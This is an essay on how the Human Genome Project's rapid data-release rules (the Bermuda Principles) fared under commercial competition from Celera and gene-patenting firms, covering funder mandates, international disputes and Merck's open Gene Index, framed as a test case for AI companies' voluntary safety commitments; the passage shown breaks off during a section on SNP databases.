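# What the genome sequencing race shows about whether AI safety commitments can survive commercial competition

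## The genome race and how to tell whether a norm survived

The Human Genome Project was an international effort, funded by governments and charities, to read the complete DNA sequence of a human being. It ran from 1990 to 2003. In 1996 its scientists agreed to publish their data within about a day of producing it. Two years later a company, Celera, set out to sequence the same genome and sell access to the result. The scientists then had to decide whether to keep giving their data to everyone, including Celera.

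AI companies face a similar choice. Since 2023 the leading ones have made voluntary public commitments on safety while competing hard for customers and investment. The genome race is over, and historians and economists have studied its records, so it is possible to check how well scientists kept a shared promise once a commercial rival appeared. But the genome scientists promised openness rather than safety, so lessons from the race may not apply to AI companies and need to be tested.

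### What sequencing produced, and why it was worth money

DNA carries hereditary information in four chemical units, or bases, written as A, C, G and T. The human genome, a person's full set of DNA, is about 3.2 billion letters long, and sequencing it means working out their exact order. The machines of the 1990s could read only short stretches, so laboratories broke the DNA into pieces, read the pieces, and used software to fit the overlaps together. The first assemblies had gaps and mistakes, and correcting those by hand was the slowest part of the job. A laboratory that published its data at once was therefore releasing errors it had not yet corrected.

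A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell uses as instructions for making proteins. The median human gene is around 17,000 letters long, according to Williams (2010), *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*. Genes differ slightly from person to person, and some of these differences, called variants, cause disease. For example, a variant of the gene HTT causes Huntington's disease. Someone who knows a gene's sequence can build a test for the variant or look for a drug that acts on the protein. They can also put the gene into bacteria and harvest the protein as a medicine, which is how companies came to make insulin and human growth hormone.

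*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), a history of the project's data rules, dates most of the legal groundwork for a business in genes to 1980. That year the US Supreme Court upheld a patent on a living thing, a bacterium that General Electric had engineered to digest hydrocarbons. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, went public the same year, and Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act, which gave universities and small businesses the first right to patent inventions they had made with public money. Two years later, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco obtained the first patent on a human gene. It covered a 654-base-pair sequence and the means of making the corresponding hormone in bacteria.

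Few people objected to patents like that one, which protected something close to a drug. The dispute began when machines could produce sequence faster than anyone could work out its function. In 1991 Craig Venter and Mark Adams, then scientists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced that they had sequenced fragments of some 600 genes active in the human brain. The NIH applied for patents on the fragments and on the longer gene copies they came from. The patent office rejected the applications in 1992, and the NIH dropped them in 1994. By then several companies were filing similar claims. The legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg wrote that gene patents had started to resemble patents on scientific information (*Patenting genome research tools and the law*, 2003). A drug developer might now need permission from the holders of patents on many genes before starting work.

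### Patents, subscriptions and a free database

A gene patent claims a DNA sequence or its uses. It lets the holder stop others from using the sequence for a fixed term, even if they found it independently. Patent offices in most of the world publish applications 18 months after filing, so the sequence does not stay secret.

With a database subscription, by contrast, the company keeps the sequence on its own computers, and customers sign a contract not to pass it on. Williams reports that drug companies paid Celera between $5 million and $15 million a year on such terms. The contract binds only the people who sign it, so a rival laboratory can still sequence the same gene. Once the rival publishes the sequence, the company has little left to sell.

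GenBank is the free alternative. It is a US government database, begun in 1982, that anyone can search and copy without a licence, and it exchanges new entries daily with sister databases in Europe and Japan. By 1992 at least 36 journals required authors to deposit their sequences in such a database as a condition of publication, so sharing data when a paper came out was already normal. In 1996 the genome scientists committed to pre-publication release, which means making data public before the people who produced it have published a paper on it. Scientists build careers on being first to publish an analysis, so the new practice worked against their interests even without competition from a company.

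Public and private bodies did not divide neatly between these options. In 2000 the US government reportedly held more patents on DNA sequences than any private firm. *Genomics in the public domain* (Eisenberg, 2000) contrasts this with the popular picture of greedy companies and generous states.

Publishing early can also stop other people from patenting. A patent claim must be new and not obvious compared with prior art, meaning everything already public when the claimant made the discovery. If a laboratory posts a sequence to GenBank on Monday and a company works out the same sequence on Wednesday, the company cannot patent the sequence or any further step that Monday's posting made obvious. A very short deadline for publishing also leaves the laboratory's own university hardly any time to file for a patent.

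Eisenberg describes several gaps in this defence. US law let discoverers file for a patent up to a year after publishing their own work, although in most other countries publication forfeited the right at once. A raw sequence also reveals little about which parts of it are genes or what they do, so under US law a researcher who later identified and characterised a gene inside a public sequence could probably still patent it. Publication could even help a company get a patent. Eisenberg imagines a university and a company that have each sequenced a different part of the same gene. Once the university posts its part, the company combines the two and files for a patent on the whole gene, which it could not have done alone.

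So prior art worked best against claims on bare sequence. Maxson Jones and colleagues largely agree that daily release blocked patents on genes whose function nobody understood, but did little to stop patents on genes with a known function and an obvious market. Daily release also worked only if the sequence was published before someone else filed a patent on it. Prospect's *The genome gets political* pointed out at the time that the 1996 agreement made no allowance for private sequencers who might overtake the public ones and file first. That is a large part of why Celera's arrival turned the project into a race.

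### Who was involved, and when

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, funded 90 percent of the project's human sequencing. This gave them a good deal of influence over everyone else.

John Sulston directed the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, which the Wellcome Trust had set up in 1993, and Robert Waterston ran the sequencing centre at Washington University in St. Louis. Both had studied a nematode worm, in a field where laboratories had long shared results before publication. They jointly proposed releasing human genome sequence daily. Francis Collins, a physician-scientist who had searched for disease genes, led the NIH's genome programme from 1993.

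Craig Venter had left the NIH to run a nonprofit sequencing institute, and in 1998 he founded Celera to sequence the human genome within three years. He already had a grievance against the public funders. In an interview a month before his death in April 2026, he said the NIH had rejected his proposal to sequence a bacterium by the shotgun method, which breaks up a whole genome at random and reassembles it by computer (Bryner (2026), in *Craig Venter*). He had nearly finished the sequencing when the rejection came, and in 1995 he published the first complete genome of a bacterium.

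Most of the dates below come from the *Human Genome Project Timeline* of the National Human Genome Research Institute, the NIH branch that Collins led. The last entry is based on a notice in *Science*, which Garrett (2005) reproduced in *More on Celera's release of genomics*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1990 | The Human Genome Project begins, with a 15-year plan |
| April 1993 | Collins takes over the NIH's genome centre |
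| February 1996 | Project leaders meet in Bermuda and endorse rapid release of human sequence |
| May 1998 | Venter's new company, later Celera, announces its plan |
| October 1998 | The public project brings its finishing date forward from 2005 to 2003 and promises a draft by 2001 |
| March 2000 | US President Bill Clinton and UK Prime Minister Tony Blair call for free access to raw genome data |
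| June 2000 | Both sides announce working drafts |
| February 2001 | The public project publishes its draft in *Nature*, Celera in *Science* |
| April 2003 | The public project declares the sequence complete |
| April to July 2005 | Celera closes its subscription database and gives its data to the public |

### Five questions to put to any promise

A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a field expect each other to follow, whether or not the law requires it. It is hard to say what would count as a norm having "held" or "collapsed". Five questions make that judgement clearer, and they apply to both rules about data and promises about safety.

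1. What exactly did people promise?
2. What did it cost them to keep the promise?
3. Who could see a breach?
4. Who could punish one?
5. What happened when money was at stake?

The exact wording matters because people tend to remember promises as tidier than they were. The text Sulston wrote on a whiteboard in Bermuda called for automatic release, "preferably daily", but the National Human Genome Research Institute now describes the decision as release within 24 hours. A laboratory that posted its data weekly would have broken a 24-hour rule but arguably complied with the whiteboard text.

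Keeping a promise proves very little if it requires no sacrifice. The worm biologists shared generously, but as Maxson Jones and colleagues remark, there was no billion-dollar market for nematode insulin. There were buyers for human sequence data. Openness was also a competitive disadvantage. Eisenberg points out that if one side publishes everything and its rival publishes nothing, the rival always knows at least as much. Celera could download the public project's data and combine it with its own, but the public project could not do the same in return.

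The people who can detect a breach are often not the people who can punish it. Anyone with an internet connection could look up what a sequencing centre had posted, but only a funder could take away its grant. Neither power applied to Celera, which was privately funded and outside the 1996 agreement, so its secrecy did not breach that agreement. Its arrival raised the question of whether the people who had agreed would keep publishing now that publishing helped a competitor.

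To judge whether a norm can survive commercial pressure, an observer needs to find a time when someone knew they could profit by breaking it. If nobody had a reason to break the norm, even years of compliance don't show whether it would hold when someone did.

### On paper, in practice, and for what reason

A norm survives on paper if the policy remains in force and people still profess it, and in practice if they still follow it. Either can happen without the other. Sulston and Waterston were releasing unfinished sequence daily, or nearly so, before the project had any rule requiring it. In 1997, a year after the Bermuda meeting, some centres were releasing data as rarely as once a quarter, although the policy favoured daily release.

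How much that second fact should count against the norm depends on whether the people who relied on the promise still got what they needed. A scientist waiting on a gene could tolerate a week's delay, but three months was long enough to lose a race for a patent. Maxson Jones and colleagues treat daily release as partly an aspiration. They argue that its looseness helped it last, and that the outcome that mattered was getting data out well before publication. That seems right for genomics, where a sequence posted after a week was still useful to other scientists and could still serve as prior art. But their standard is generous, and without that test a careless reader could use it to excuse almost anything.

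The reason for a lapse also matters. Technical problems caused the quarterly releases of 1997, so they are poor evidence that competition weakens commitments. Privacy is another reason to depart from full openness. A genome can identify the person it came from, so some projects use controlled access, releasing data only to approved researchers who accept terms of use. A field that moves from open release to controlled access to protect privacy has changed its norm, but not necessarily because of competition.

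The two are harder to tell apart when an organisation has both motives, or cites the respectable one to cover the other. It helps to ask whether the organisation would have made the same change with no rival in the market, and whether the change came soon after a rival's move. The terms of access often reveal more than the stated reason. For example, if a company withholds data to protect patients, paying a fee should not be enough to get access.

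## The Bermuda rules: from a show of hands to a condition of funding

The Bermuda Principles, a 1996 agreement to release sequence data rapidly, began as a show of hands at a meeting in Bermuda. About 50 people took part, most of whom had no authority to bind anyone. Within two years, the main funders had made rapid release a condition of funding, and the German and Japanese governments had dropped their resistance to it.

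### Daily release among the worm biologists

The practice came from laboratories that studied *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a small nematode worm. The biologist Sydney Brenner started the field in Cambridge in the 1960s, and by the late 1980s about 100 laboratories worked on the worm. Their projects took years and produced few papers, so the laboratories kept each other informed through workshops and a newsletter, the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*. This helped keep groups from spending years on the same job, though some still did. Young researchers who needed papers to finish a thesis or win a permanent post found the custom harder to follow than did the staff in Cambridge, who were under little pressure to publish.

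In 1983 Sulston set out to build a physical map of the worm's genome, an ordered set of overlapping DNA fragments covering it from end to end. One or two laboratories could make the fragments and work out how they overlapped, but placing known genes on them needed the whole field, so the map improved faster if everyone could see it. Sulston sent out copies on magnetic tape, often after a wait of a month or more. James Watson, who was then running the NIH's genome programme, saw a nearly finished version taped to a wall at a meeting in 1989. According to Maxson Jones and colleagues, he decided there that the human project should copy the worm biologists' methods, including their habit of sharing.

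Sequence was harder to share than maps because early drafts were full of errors. Until 1993 Sulston and Waterston released sequence only after people had checked and corrected it, though they released it as soon as that was done. Then the computational biologist Phil Green and his colleagues improved the software that pieced fragments together and scored how reliable each letter was. In February 1994 Sulston and Waterston offered unfinished sequence to any worm biologist who asked for it. Around the end of that year they began posting it daily on their own websites, since the public databases did not yet accept unfinished data.

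By then Sulston had another reason for immediate release. After a workshop on human chromosome 22, he told Waterston that it had to be an "absolute rule" if their centres were to gain other scientists' trust. Human geneticists had spent the previous decade racing each other to disease genes and hiding what they found. Waterston's laboratory was also publishing fragments of human genes within 48 hours, in a project funded by the drug company Merck.

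Daily release was unusual even among people who shared data early. The table shows release times in use around the start of 1996, as Maxson Jones and colleagues describe them.

| Group or rule | Time from producing data to releasing it |
|---|---|
| Waterston's centre, St. Louis | Nightly |
| Sulston's Sanger Centre | Weekly |
| Marker maps of the mouse and human genomes | 30 days, recently cut from 90 |
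| US project on the plant *Arabidopsis* | 3 months |
| 1992 rule of the NIH and the US Department of Energy | 6 months |
| German genome programme | Up to 9 months |
| Most of biology | On publication |

A month before its director proposed daily release for everyone, then, the Sanger Centre was posting once a week.

The six-month rule of 1992 was the closest thing to an official precedent. The two US agencies allowed the time so that scientists could check their data, gain some advantage from their work and file for patents. Mark Guyer and Jane Peterson, two NIH officials from those years, discussed the rule in a 2011 interview, transcribed in University of Adelaide and Duke University's *Informed consent for* (the title comes from the consent form at the front). Peterson remembered the rule as "almost impossible to police". Even with a generous deadline, the agencies had no good way to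 know what a laboratory was holding back, and each group accused the others of claiming more than the databases contained. She was talking about maps, which had no agreed standards, so sequence might have been easier to monitor.

### The proposal and its wording

The Wellcome Trust paid for the Bermuda meeting, which took place in late February 1996. Its main purpose was to divide up the work. Laboratories had squabbled over chromosomes during the mapping years, and 99 percent of the human genome had yet to be sequenced. Delegates spent much of their time reporting what each centre had produced and what it hoped to produce next.

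Accounts differ on how much Sulston and Waterston surprised the others. Collins's handwritten notes show them raising immediate release partway through the meeting. Guyer remembered them proposing it at the end, in a "race against time" before people left for the airport, and Peterson said that NIH staff had no warning of it. But Cook-Deegan, Ankeny and Maxson Jones (2017), in *Sharing Data to Build a Medical Information Commons*, write that most delegates expected a data policy to be a main agenda item. Eric Lander, who led a large sequencing centre at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, recalled discussing the idea with the pair beforehand. Most likely everyone knew that data release would come up, but only some knew that Sulston and Waterston would propose daily release.

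Guyer also remembered an argument of Sulston's that he seldom heard repeated later. The big centres were about to receive a great deal of money, and Sulston expected other scientists to suspect them of using it to monopolise the genome. If the centres published everything immediately, nobody could accuse them of hoarding. Guyer thought blocking patents was another major motive at the meeting, while Peterson could not recall anyone mentioning it. Collins's notes support Guyer's account, as they record the view that sequence with no known function was not a proper subject for a patent.

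In the final session Sulston wrote the draft on a whiteboard while Waterston led the discussion. It had two operative clauses:

- Centres would automatically release assemblies longer than 1 kilobase, "preferably daily". A kilobase is 1,000 letters. These drafts would go on each laboratory's own website.
- Centres would immediately submit finished, annotated sequence to the public databases. Annotated means that someone has marked the known genes and other features.

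The threshold was 1 kilobase, the length above which the worm groups thought an assembly was likely to be accurate. Guyer recalled that delegates kept pushing the minimum lower until they were close to publishing single machine readings, then drew back. The 1997 meeting raised the threshold to 2 kilobases.

Automatic release mattered as much as daily release. If a computer posts every assembly above a set length, nobody at the centre can delay a batch because it contains an interesting gene.

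The published version was weaker. The Human Genome Organisation, an international body that was meant to coordinate the field, published a summary under which assemblies "should be released as soon as possible" and only "some centres" would release them daily. In a memo after the meeting, Guyer wrote that weekly release might be enough. The summary covered only large centres funded for the public good, and it included a request that funding agencies foster the principles. It left out the position on patents and, like the whiteboard, set no 24-hour deadline.

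### Objections and a doubtful vote

Most of the objections concerned the quality of the data. One delegate said many people at the table disliked "baring their soul on a nightly basis", because everyone would see when their work had gone wrong. Another asked why a centre should not finish each piece first and post it a week later.

Maynard Olson, a yeast geneticist who led one of the American sequencing centres, was so opposed that he boycotted the meeting. He favoured open access and did not want to patent sequence, but he complained that a laboratory head needed more than 24 hours to check whether the machine was running properly and the technician knew what to do. Afterwards he wrote to Waterston objecting to the "unwise conversion of a technical issue into a moral one".

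Craig Venter and Mark Adams made a similar case in the journal *Science*. They objected to imposing nightly release on every laboratory, though not to some centres choosing it, because scientists would be publishing results that neither they nor anyone else had properly reviewed. Olson raised the same worry in his letter and had no commercial stake, which is a reason not to attribute the objection to commercial self-interest, even though Venter founded Celera two years later.

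Sulston answered that the daily posting was only a preview, which people could use or ignore, and that the finished sequence would go through the same checks as before. That dealt with the fear that errors would contaminate the permanent record. It was less helpful to a small laboratory that lacked the Sanger Centre's computers and staff and would have to build a nightly posting system while still learning to sequence.

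The delegates then voted by a show of hands, each "on a personal basis". Guyer reported that they agreed unanimously. Collins wrote "endorsed unanimously" in one place in his notes and "I think we agreed" in another. Michael Morgan, who organised the meeting for the Wellcome Trust, remembered some dissent. Olson, who was not there, later doubted that even a majority had been in favour. Venter may not have been in the room. Several people recalled him leaving early, but Guyer remembered him arguing against the proposal and still being unhappy about it while travelling back to Washington with the group.

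A clear vote would not have changed much. The German, French and Japanese delegates could not commit their governments without consulting them. Collins thought most people in the room had no authority to make the decision, and he was unsure about his own.

### Grant terms, yearly counts and the threat of exclusion

The Wellcome Trust acted first, writing the principles into its grants for human sequencing during 1996. Its officials had some doubts about how the scheme would work, but the prospect of outsiders taking the data and patenting it persuaded them. The condition was easy for the trust to impose because its money went to the Sanger Centre, where the staff had helped to invent the rule and wanted to follow it.

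The NIH faced a harder job, because its money went to scientists who disagreed about daily release. In January 1996 its genome centre had named six winners of pilot grants for human sequencing. They included Waterston and Lander, who supported daily release, and Olson and Adams, two of its best-known critics. The grants ran for two years, with a third that depended on performance. On 9 April, with funding due to begin that month, the NIH attached a condition to the grants (a funder mandate) that grantees should release human sequence into the public domain "as rapidly as possible". This obliged Olson and Adams to release quickly, but the terms did not specify daily release.

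The condition was hard to escape because the two funders were so large. Maxson Jones and colleagues note that the two provided nearly 90 percent of the funding, which paid for nearly the same share of the human sequence. Cook-Deegan and colleagues conclude that the two could effectively have finished the genome without partners. A partner that refused to comply would have lost its place, and the project would have continued without it.

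The US Department of Energy is an example of how this worked on an organisation with its own money. The department had helped launch the genome project, and some of its leaders resented the NIH's dominance. Aristides Patrinos, who ran its biology programme, was sceptical of nightly release. The department never issued a formal policy on it, but by 1997 it was trying to hold its scientists to the strictest reading of the principles, and by 1998 it was complying. Patrinos later said that the NIH could easily have ignored a protest from him.

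Grant terms do little if nobody checks them. Centres declared on a shared website which stretches of the genome they meant to sequence, and delegates at the yearly meetings compared what each had promised with what it had released. From 1997 a centre could claim only about three times as much sequence as it had released in the previous year. Waterston's rule of thumb was that unreleased data didn't count. This reversed the usual incentive, since a centre that held data back could reserve less of the genome and lost standing within the project. Elbert Branscomb, who directed the Department of Energy's sequencing institute, called the method "punishment by public humiliation".

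A yearly count will show whether a centre is hoarding its data, but not how promptly it posts. A centre that posts everything once a quarter ends the year with the same total as one that posts every night.

The threat of expulsion backed up the counting. Some delegates at the 1996 meeting had asked whether funders should end the grants of anyone who seriously defaulted. Cook-Deegan and colleagues write that centres that failed to deliver sequence, or fell short on quality, could lose their funding and their place in the project. China had to accept daily release to join in 1999. Maxson Jones and colleagues describe more warnings and threats than cancelled grants, which suggests that the prospect of exclusion was usually enough to make centres comply.

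### Why the NIH could not ban patents

The NIH could tell its grantees when to publish, but it could not forbid them to patent. The Bayh-Dole Act gave grantees first claim on their own inventions, and a blanket ban in the grant terms would have taken that right away. Elke Jordan, deputy director of the NIH's genome centre, told *Science* in 1996 that neither the NIH nor the Department of Energy could legally stop researchers or their institutions from applying for patents.

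The NIH's April 1996 policy relied on discouraging patents. The NIH acknowledged that grantees could keep title to their inventions, but stated that raw human sequence, without further biological information, lacked the specific usefulness that a patent requires. It warned that patents on large blocks of sequence could deter later inventions, and said it would monitor whether grantees sought them. Cook-Deegan and colleagues read this as a hint that anyone who filed for such a patent would lose funding.

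The Act does let an agency restrict the grantee's rights if it makes a formal "determination of exceptional circumstances". The NIH never filed one for the genome project.

The NIH may not have needed to ban patents on raw sequence. Maxson Jones and colleagues find that the centres appear to have avoided them. Daily publication made such patents hard to get, since the posted data counted as prior art. The NIH could require early publication without affecting anyone's ownership of an invention, and this achieved part of what a ban would have done.

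Under the Bermuda Principles, American scientists could still patent genes of known function, and they had a year after publishing to file. In June 1998 Collins told a congressional committee that, to the project's knowledge, none of the genome centres was filing for intellectual property protection. Maxson Jones and colleagues think he must have meant patents on uncharacterised fragments, because the project's own laboratories were patenting plenty of genetic material.

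### Germany: nine months' delay and a letter from Washington

Scientists in most other countries had no such one-year grace period, so daily release threatened their patents on well-understood genes as well as on raw sequence. In the dispute with Germany, the Americans were therefore asking other governments to give up gene patents that American universities could still obtain.

The German research ministry had started its genome programme in 1995, partly to help the country's drug and biotechnology companies develop products. When critics complained that industry was contributing nothing, the ministry brought eight firms, among them Bayer, BASF, Hoechst and Schering, into a consortium. The firms paid for an agency to handle patents and licences, and in return they got an early look at the data. The arrangement had three stages:

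1. A laboratory deposited its data in a central database and could ask for up to six months of confidentiality.
2. The firms then had three months of privileged access, in which they could propose collaborations or negotiate licences with the owners of the data.
3. After that the data became public.

The firms did not pay for any sequencing. The ministry believed its timetable was normal for the field, and Maxson Jones and colleagues agree. The NIH and the Department of Energy had themselves allowed six months as recently as 1992.

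Delegates at the second Bermuda meeting, early in 1997, disagreed. They feared that other governments would want the same deal for their own companies, and that rival laboratories would resequence the regions Germany was sequencing rather than wait. On 21 March Collins and Patrinos wrote to the ministry that if the restrictions continued, the German programme was "not, in fact, participating in the Human Genome Project".

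The pressure also came from inside Germany. André Rosenthal, who led the country's sequencing consortium and had once worked in Sulston's laboratory, defended daily release on television and radio. He threatened to turn down a grant of nearly 20 million marks (about $12 million) unless he could publish immediately. At about the same time, he was also arranging to spend half his week at an institute funded by Schering, one of the eight firms, and he assured Morgan that this would not affect his promise to publish.

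The ministry had already informally suspended the firms' early access in March. In May it held a summit in Bonn and, by its own account, invited all the important American and British figures, none of whom came. By the 1998 meeting it had formally lifted the rule for the sequencing centres, and the delegates applauded. Other German genome laboratories, which were not part of the international project and so could not lose a place in it, stayed under the old terms until 2004.

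The ministry later said its main motive had been to keep German scientists as equal members of the project. It is less clear how much the firms gave up. In 2013 the ministry could not trace any patents to the period of early access, but the policy had applied to the sequencing centres too briefly to show much about what a longer head start would have been worth.

The German ministry was not willing to test whether the threat of exclusion was real. Guyer believed that the others were ready to go ahead without Germany. Peterson was less sure about the timing. As she remembered it, nobody felt confident enough in the early days to take over a region that another group had claimed, and that confidence came later.

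### Japan and France: changed practice without a written rule

Japan's Science and Technology Agency paid for four sequencing groups and had no firm policy on unfinished data. Finished sequence had to pass through the agency's database. By 1998 a group had up to three months to submit it, and the agency then took about three more to check it. Some delegates suspected that the agency was using the time to look for patents, though they had no proof.

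In March 1998 Collins, Patrinos and Morgan wrote to Ken-ichi Matsubara, a senior figure in Japanese genomics who ran none of the four groups. They complained that only one group, Yoshiyuki Sakaki's in Tokyo, appeared to be releasing drafts quickly, and that the agency was holding finished data for "an undefined period". They warned of consequences for international cooperation. Parts of the letter were unfair, because the report of the 1997 meeting had given the checking period as three months, and a scientist in Sakaki's group later recalled that a second group, at Keio University, had also been releasing its drafts.

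The agency never adopted the Bermuda Principles. A new programme under Sakaki began in October 1998 and followed them, while two of the older groups finished their grants on the original terms. Sakaki said that Japanese scientists were in no position to ask for anything in writing, and called what they got a "non-written agreement".

French officials avoided a confrontation. Genoscope, the national sequencing centre, opened in 1997 under Jean Weissenbach, and that summer the government was still considering giving French companies privileged access to its data. Weissenbach had watched the German dispute and feared the same treatment. He released data from Genoscope's own projects daily but could not promise the same for joint projects with other French laboratories, because the research ministry wanted patents in return for its money. None of those joint projects involved the human genome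 at the time, so the exception did not harm the public project. There was never a formal policy, and Weissenbach said it was "easier to just follow the rules".

Cook-Deegan and colleagues wrote in 2017 that by early 1998 the Bermuda Principles were a condition of large sequencing grants in every participating country. The fuller history that the same three scholars published a year later contradicts this. Only the NIH's genome programme and the Wellcome Trust wrote the principles into policy, while the other funders overlooked their own rules or made exceptions. Japan's written policies were out of line in 1998, but the gap in what scientists were doing was closing. Unwritten exceptions are weak because a new minister or agency head can end them without announcing anything, but the sequencing was over within five years, before anyone had much occasion to try.

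### Who complied, and what the loose wording did

In the early years, the centres fell well short of releasing data daily. When the NIH set up its pilot grants in 1996, even releasing data within a few days or weeks was an optimistic target for most of them. Technical problems like those that led to quarterly releases in 1997 continued into 1998. Some heads of centres never tried to post daily because they thought it unrealistic or unwise. The record rests largely on what the centres told each other, so it may overstate how quickly the slower ones released data.

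Guyer, when asked whether data sharing was an established norm by 1997, replied, "On paper, yes." Peterson said it was a "continual headache" to get 14 or 15 centres to predict their output accurately, produce it and then release all of it.

Compliance did improve. Between the 1997 and 1998 meetings, GenBank agreed to accept unfinished sequence, so centres no longer had to rely on their own websites. The software also got better. In 1999, after Celera's arrival had made the rules a point of public pride, the project concentrated its work in five large centres that could manage daily posting. Some of the improvement therefore came from moving work away from centres that had struggled, not just from scientists changing their habits.

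Maxson Jones and colleagues argue that loose wording helped the principles last, and for the 1996 vote this is persuasive. If the text on Sulston's whiteboard had required release within 24 hours, with penalties, many of the people who raised their hands would have had to refuse, including any whose machines could not meet the deadline and any whose governments had other plans. Because the text said "preferably daily", they could agree on rapid release while still arguing about how rapid it should be.

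Flexibility does not explain why the centres then moved in that direction, since many loose rules stay loose. In the late 1980s a French centre for genetic mapping asked its collaborators to make their data public within a year or on publication, but it had no means of enforcing this. The NIH's six-month rule was precise and lenient, and Peterson still could not tell who was obeying it. The Bermuda Principles were far more demanding than either, but anyone could check a centre's website for new sequence. The delegates also met every year to compare the figures, and two funders who wanted the rule to work paid most of the costs. *Bermuda's Legacy* (Contreras, 2010) describes the principles as an achievement of "private ordering", in which a field makes its own rules without legislation. The label is fair as long as it allows for the funders' role, because without them Sulston and Waterston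 would have had only a custom for their own two laboratories.

The rule was also narrow. Guyer stressed in 2011 that the delegates had limited it to large-scale sequencing centres and had never meant it to cover individual scientists with ordinary research grants. For years he had to remind people of this, because many believed that everyone in genomics had to release everything. Peterson, by contrast, feared that each exception for an individual project would weaken the habit of releasing data, and that the habit might prove to be "a bubble that goes away".

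## Drug companies that paid for open data: the Merck Gene Index and the SNP Consortium

The Bermuda Principles relied on funders who could withhold grants. Some drug companies also paid for scientists to release genetic data quickly, although no rule required the companies to do so. They used such data to develop drugs and expected to lose money if someone else owned it.

### Gene fragments and the first patent claims

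To make a protein, a cell first copies the gene into a messenger molecule. Scientists can collect the messengers from a tissue and convert them back into DNA, which gives copies of only the genes active in that tissue. In 1991 sequencing each copy in full was slow, so Venter read just 300 to 500 letters of each, enough to tell one gene from another. He called these fragments expressed sequence tags. His laboratory could produce almost 100 a day, according to *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* (Sturdy, 2025).

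A tag shows that a gene exists and is active, but not what the gene does. The NIH's disputed patent applications covered 337 tags in June 1991 and another 2,375 the following February. A patent lawyer at Genentech had suggested filing them because he thought companies might not spend money developing a gene into a product unless they could license a patent.

James Watson said that "virtually any monkey" could do the work. He clashed with the NIH's director, Bernadine Healy, over the patents and other matters, and resigned as head of its genome programme in 1992. Industry's opposition was more surprising, because companies were supposed to benefit. The trade associations for drug makers and biotechnology firms both objected, partly because a drug developer might need many licences. Their objections changed the mind of Rebecca Eisenberg, who had earlier judged that DNA patents probably served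 the public. Healy's successor, Harold Varmus, consulted Eisenberg and dropped the patent applications in early 1994.

By then private companies were claiming far more than the NIH had. In 1992 a new company, Human Genome Sciences, agreed to pay Venter's nonprofit, The Institute for Genomic Research (TIGR), $70 million over ten years for the rights to its discoveries. By early 1994 Human Genome Sciences had filed for patents on 9,900 sequences, and its competitor Incyte said it had filed on 40,000 more.

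While both companies waited for the patent office, they made money by controlling access to their databases. *Intellectual Property Issues in Genomics* (Eisenberg, 1996) compared their deals with Merck's approach.

| Who paid | What they paid for | Price |
|---|---|---|
| SmithKline Beecham | Three years of exclusive access to Human Genome Sciences' database | $125 million, plus royalties |
| Pfizer and Upjohn | Non-exclusive access to Incyte's database | About $20 million to $25 million each, including Incyte shares, plus royalties |
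| Merck | Sequences that anyone could use | Under $10 million |

### Merck's cheaper bet

Merck made its money from drugs, so it had no business in sequence data to protect. Alan Williamson, a Merck vice president, worried that broad patents on poorly understood genes would delay work on new medicines. TIGR was also opening its database to academics on terms that excluded drug company scientists, and Hoke's *Misguided Expectations?*, a report in *The Scientist*, attributed Merck's decision to anger at those terms.

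In autumn 1994 Merck announced it would pay Waterston's laboratory to produce the same kind of tags and deposit them in GenBank. The laboratory posted them within 48 hours, and Merck saw them no sooner than anyone else. Cook-Deegan and colleagues explain that the money came from a nonprofit unit of Merck, so the company had to show it had no privileged access.

By March 1995 the laboratory was adding about 1,000 tags a day, according to the newsletter of NCBI, the government centre that runs GenBank. Maxson Jones and colleagues put the total at about 163,000 sequences by August. Merges (2004) reports in *A New Dynamism in the Public Domain* that the collection, which Merck called the Gene Index, had passed 800,000 by 1998.

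Giving the data away made it cheaper to produce. Washington University already had publicly funded equipment and staff, and Merck got other materials for almost nothing because it was acting as a public benefactor. Merck could also expect university scientists to use the tags for early research at public expense, which might point to new drugs sooner. It was also clearly behind at least two companies in collecting tags. A company in that position may still be able to publish enough to stop the leader from owning the data, and Eisenberg observes that laggards in sequencing races praise the public domain more often than leaders do.

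The private databases survived better than some observers had predicted. Seven of Incyte's eight subscribers signed up after Merck's announcement, and Human Genome Sciences and SmithKline sold access to four more drug companies for at least $140 million. Both databases could include everything in GenBank along with their own sequences, notes and software. US patent applications were also secret at the time, so nobody using a public tag could be sure that one of the companies had not already claimed it.

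It is harder to say how many patents Merck prevented. Merges credits the index with helping to ease the threat, but Eisenberg wrote in 2000 that publishing tags now seemed unlikely to block patents on the full genes. The US patent office granted Incyte a patent on some of its tags in October 1998, but from 2001 it required applicants to show a "substantial" use for a sequence. Williamson had argued against patents on tags, citing the Gene Index as a sign that drug companies did not want them. Merck's spending may therefore have done as much to influence the patent office as to create prior art.

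### TIGR's break with Human Genome Sciences

Merck's project also loosened the restrictions on TIGR's data. If an academic wanted a TIGR sequence that was not yet public, their university had to give Human Genome Sciences an option to license any resulting product. The terms were easier once a matching sequence appeared in a public database, so each tag from Waterston's laboratory could bring a TIGR sequence under the easier terms without Human Genome Sciences' consent.

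In June 1997 TIGR and Human Genome Sciences ended their arrangement. The company stopped its payments, which would have totaled more than $38 million over the next five and a half years, and gave up its rights to TIGR's future work. Accounts from the time suggest that TIGR's other funders were a more direct cause of the split than Merck's release, which had weakened the company's hold on the data. William Haseltine, who ran Human Genome Sciences, told *BioWorld Today* that TIGR was caught between the company and outside funders. Some of those funders demanded rapid publication of raw sequence, which the 1992 agreement prevented. The NIH's 1996 grant to Mark Adams, who worked at TIGR, carried such a condition.

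Venter said that giving up the $38 million "tells you how important it was to us". Human Genome News (1998) reported that TIGR released 40 million letters of microbial sequence on the day of the announcement. But Human Genome Sciences was happy to stop paying. Haseltine said the company had collected more than ten times as much human data on its own as it had with TIGR, and it wanted the money for drug development. Under the terms in TIGR (1997), a joint press release, the company kept all patents on TIGR's earlier work. TIGR also promised to make no commercial deals for four years on certain protein drugs the company was developing.

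### Ten competitors and a free map of variants

By 1997 the competition had moved on to genetic variants. Drug companies were most interested in single-letter variants, called single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs). They hoped to use SNPs to find genes involved in disease and to predict how patients would respond to a drug. In July 1997 Abbott Laboratories announced that it would invest up to $45 million in Genset, a French company, to build private SNP databases and patent the most promising variants. According to Sturdy, Bristol-Myers Squibb was reportedly planning something similar with two partners.

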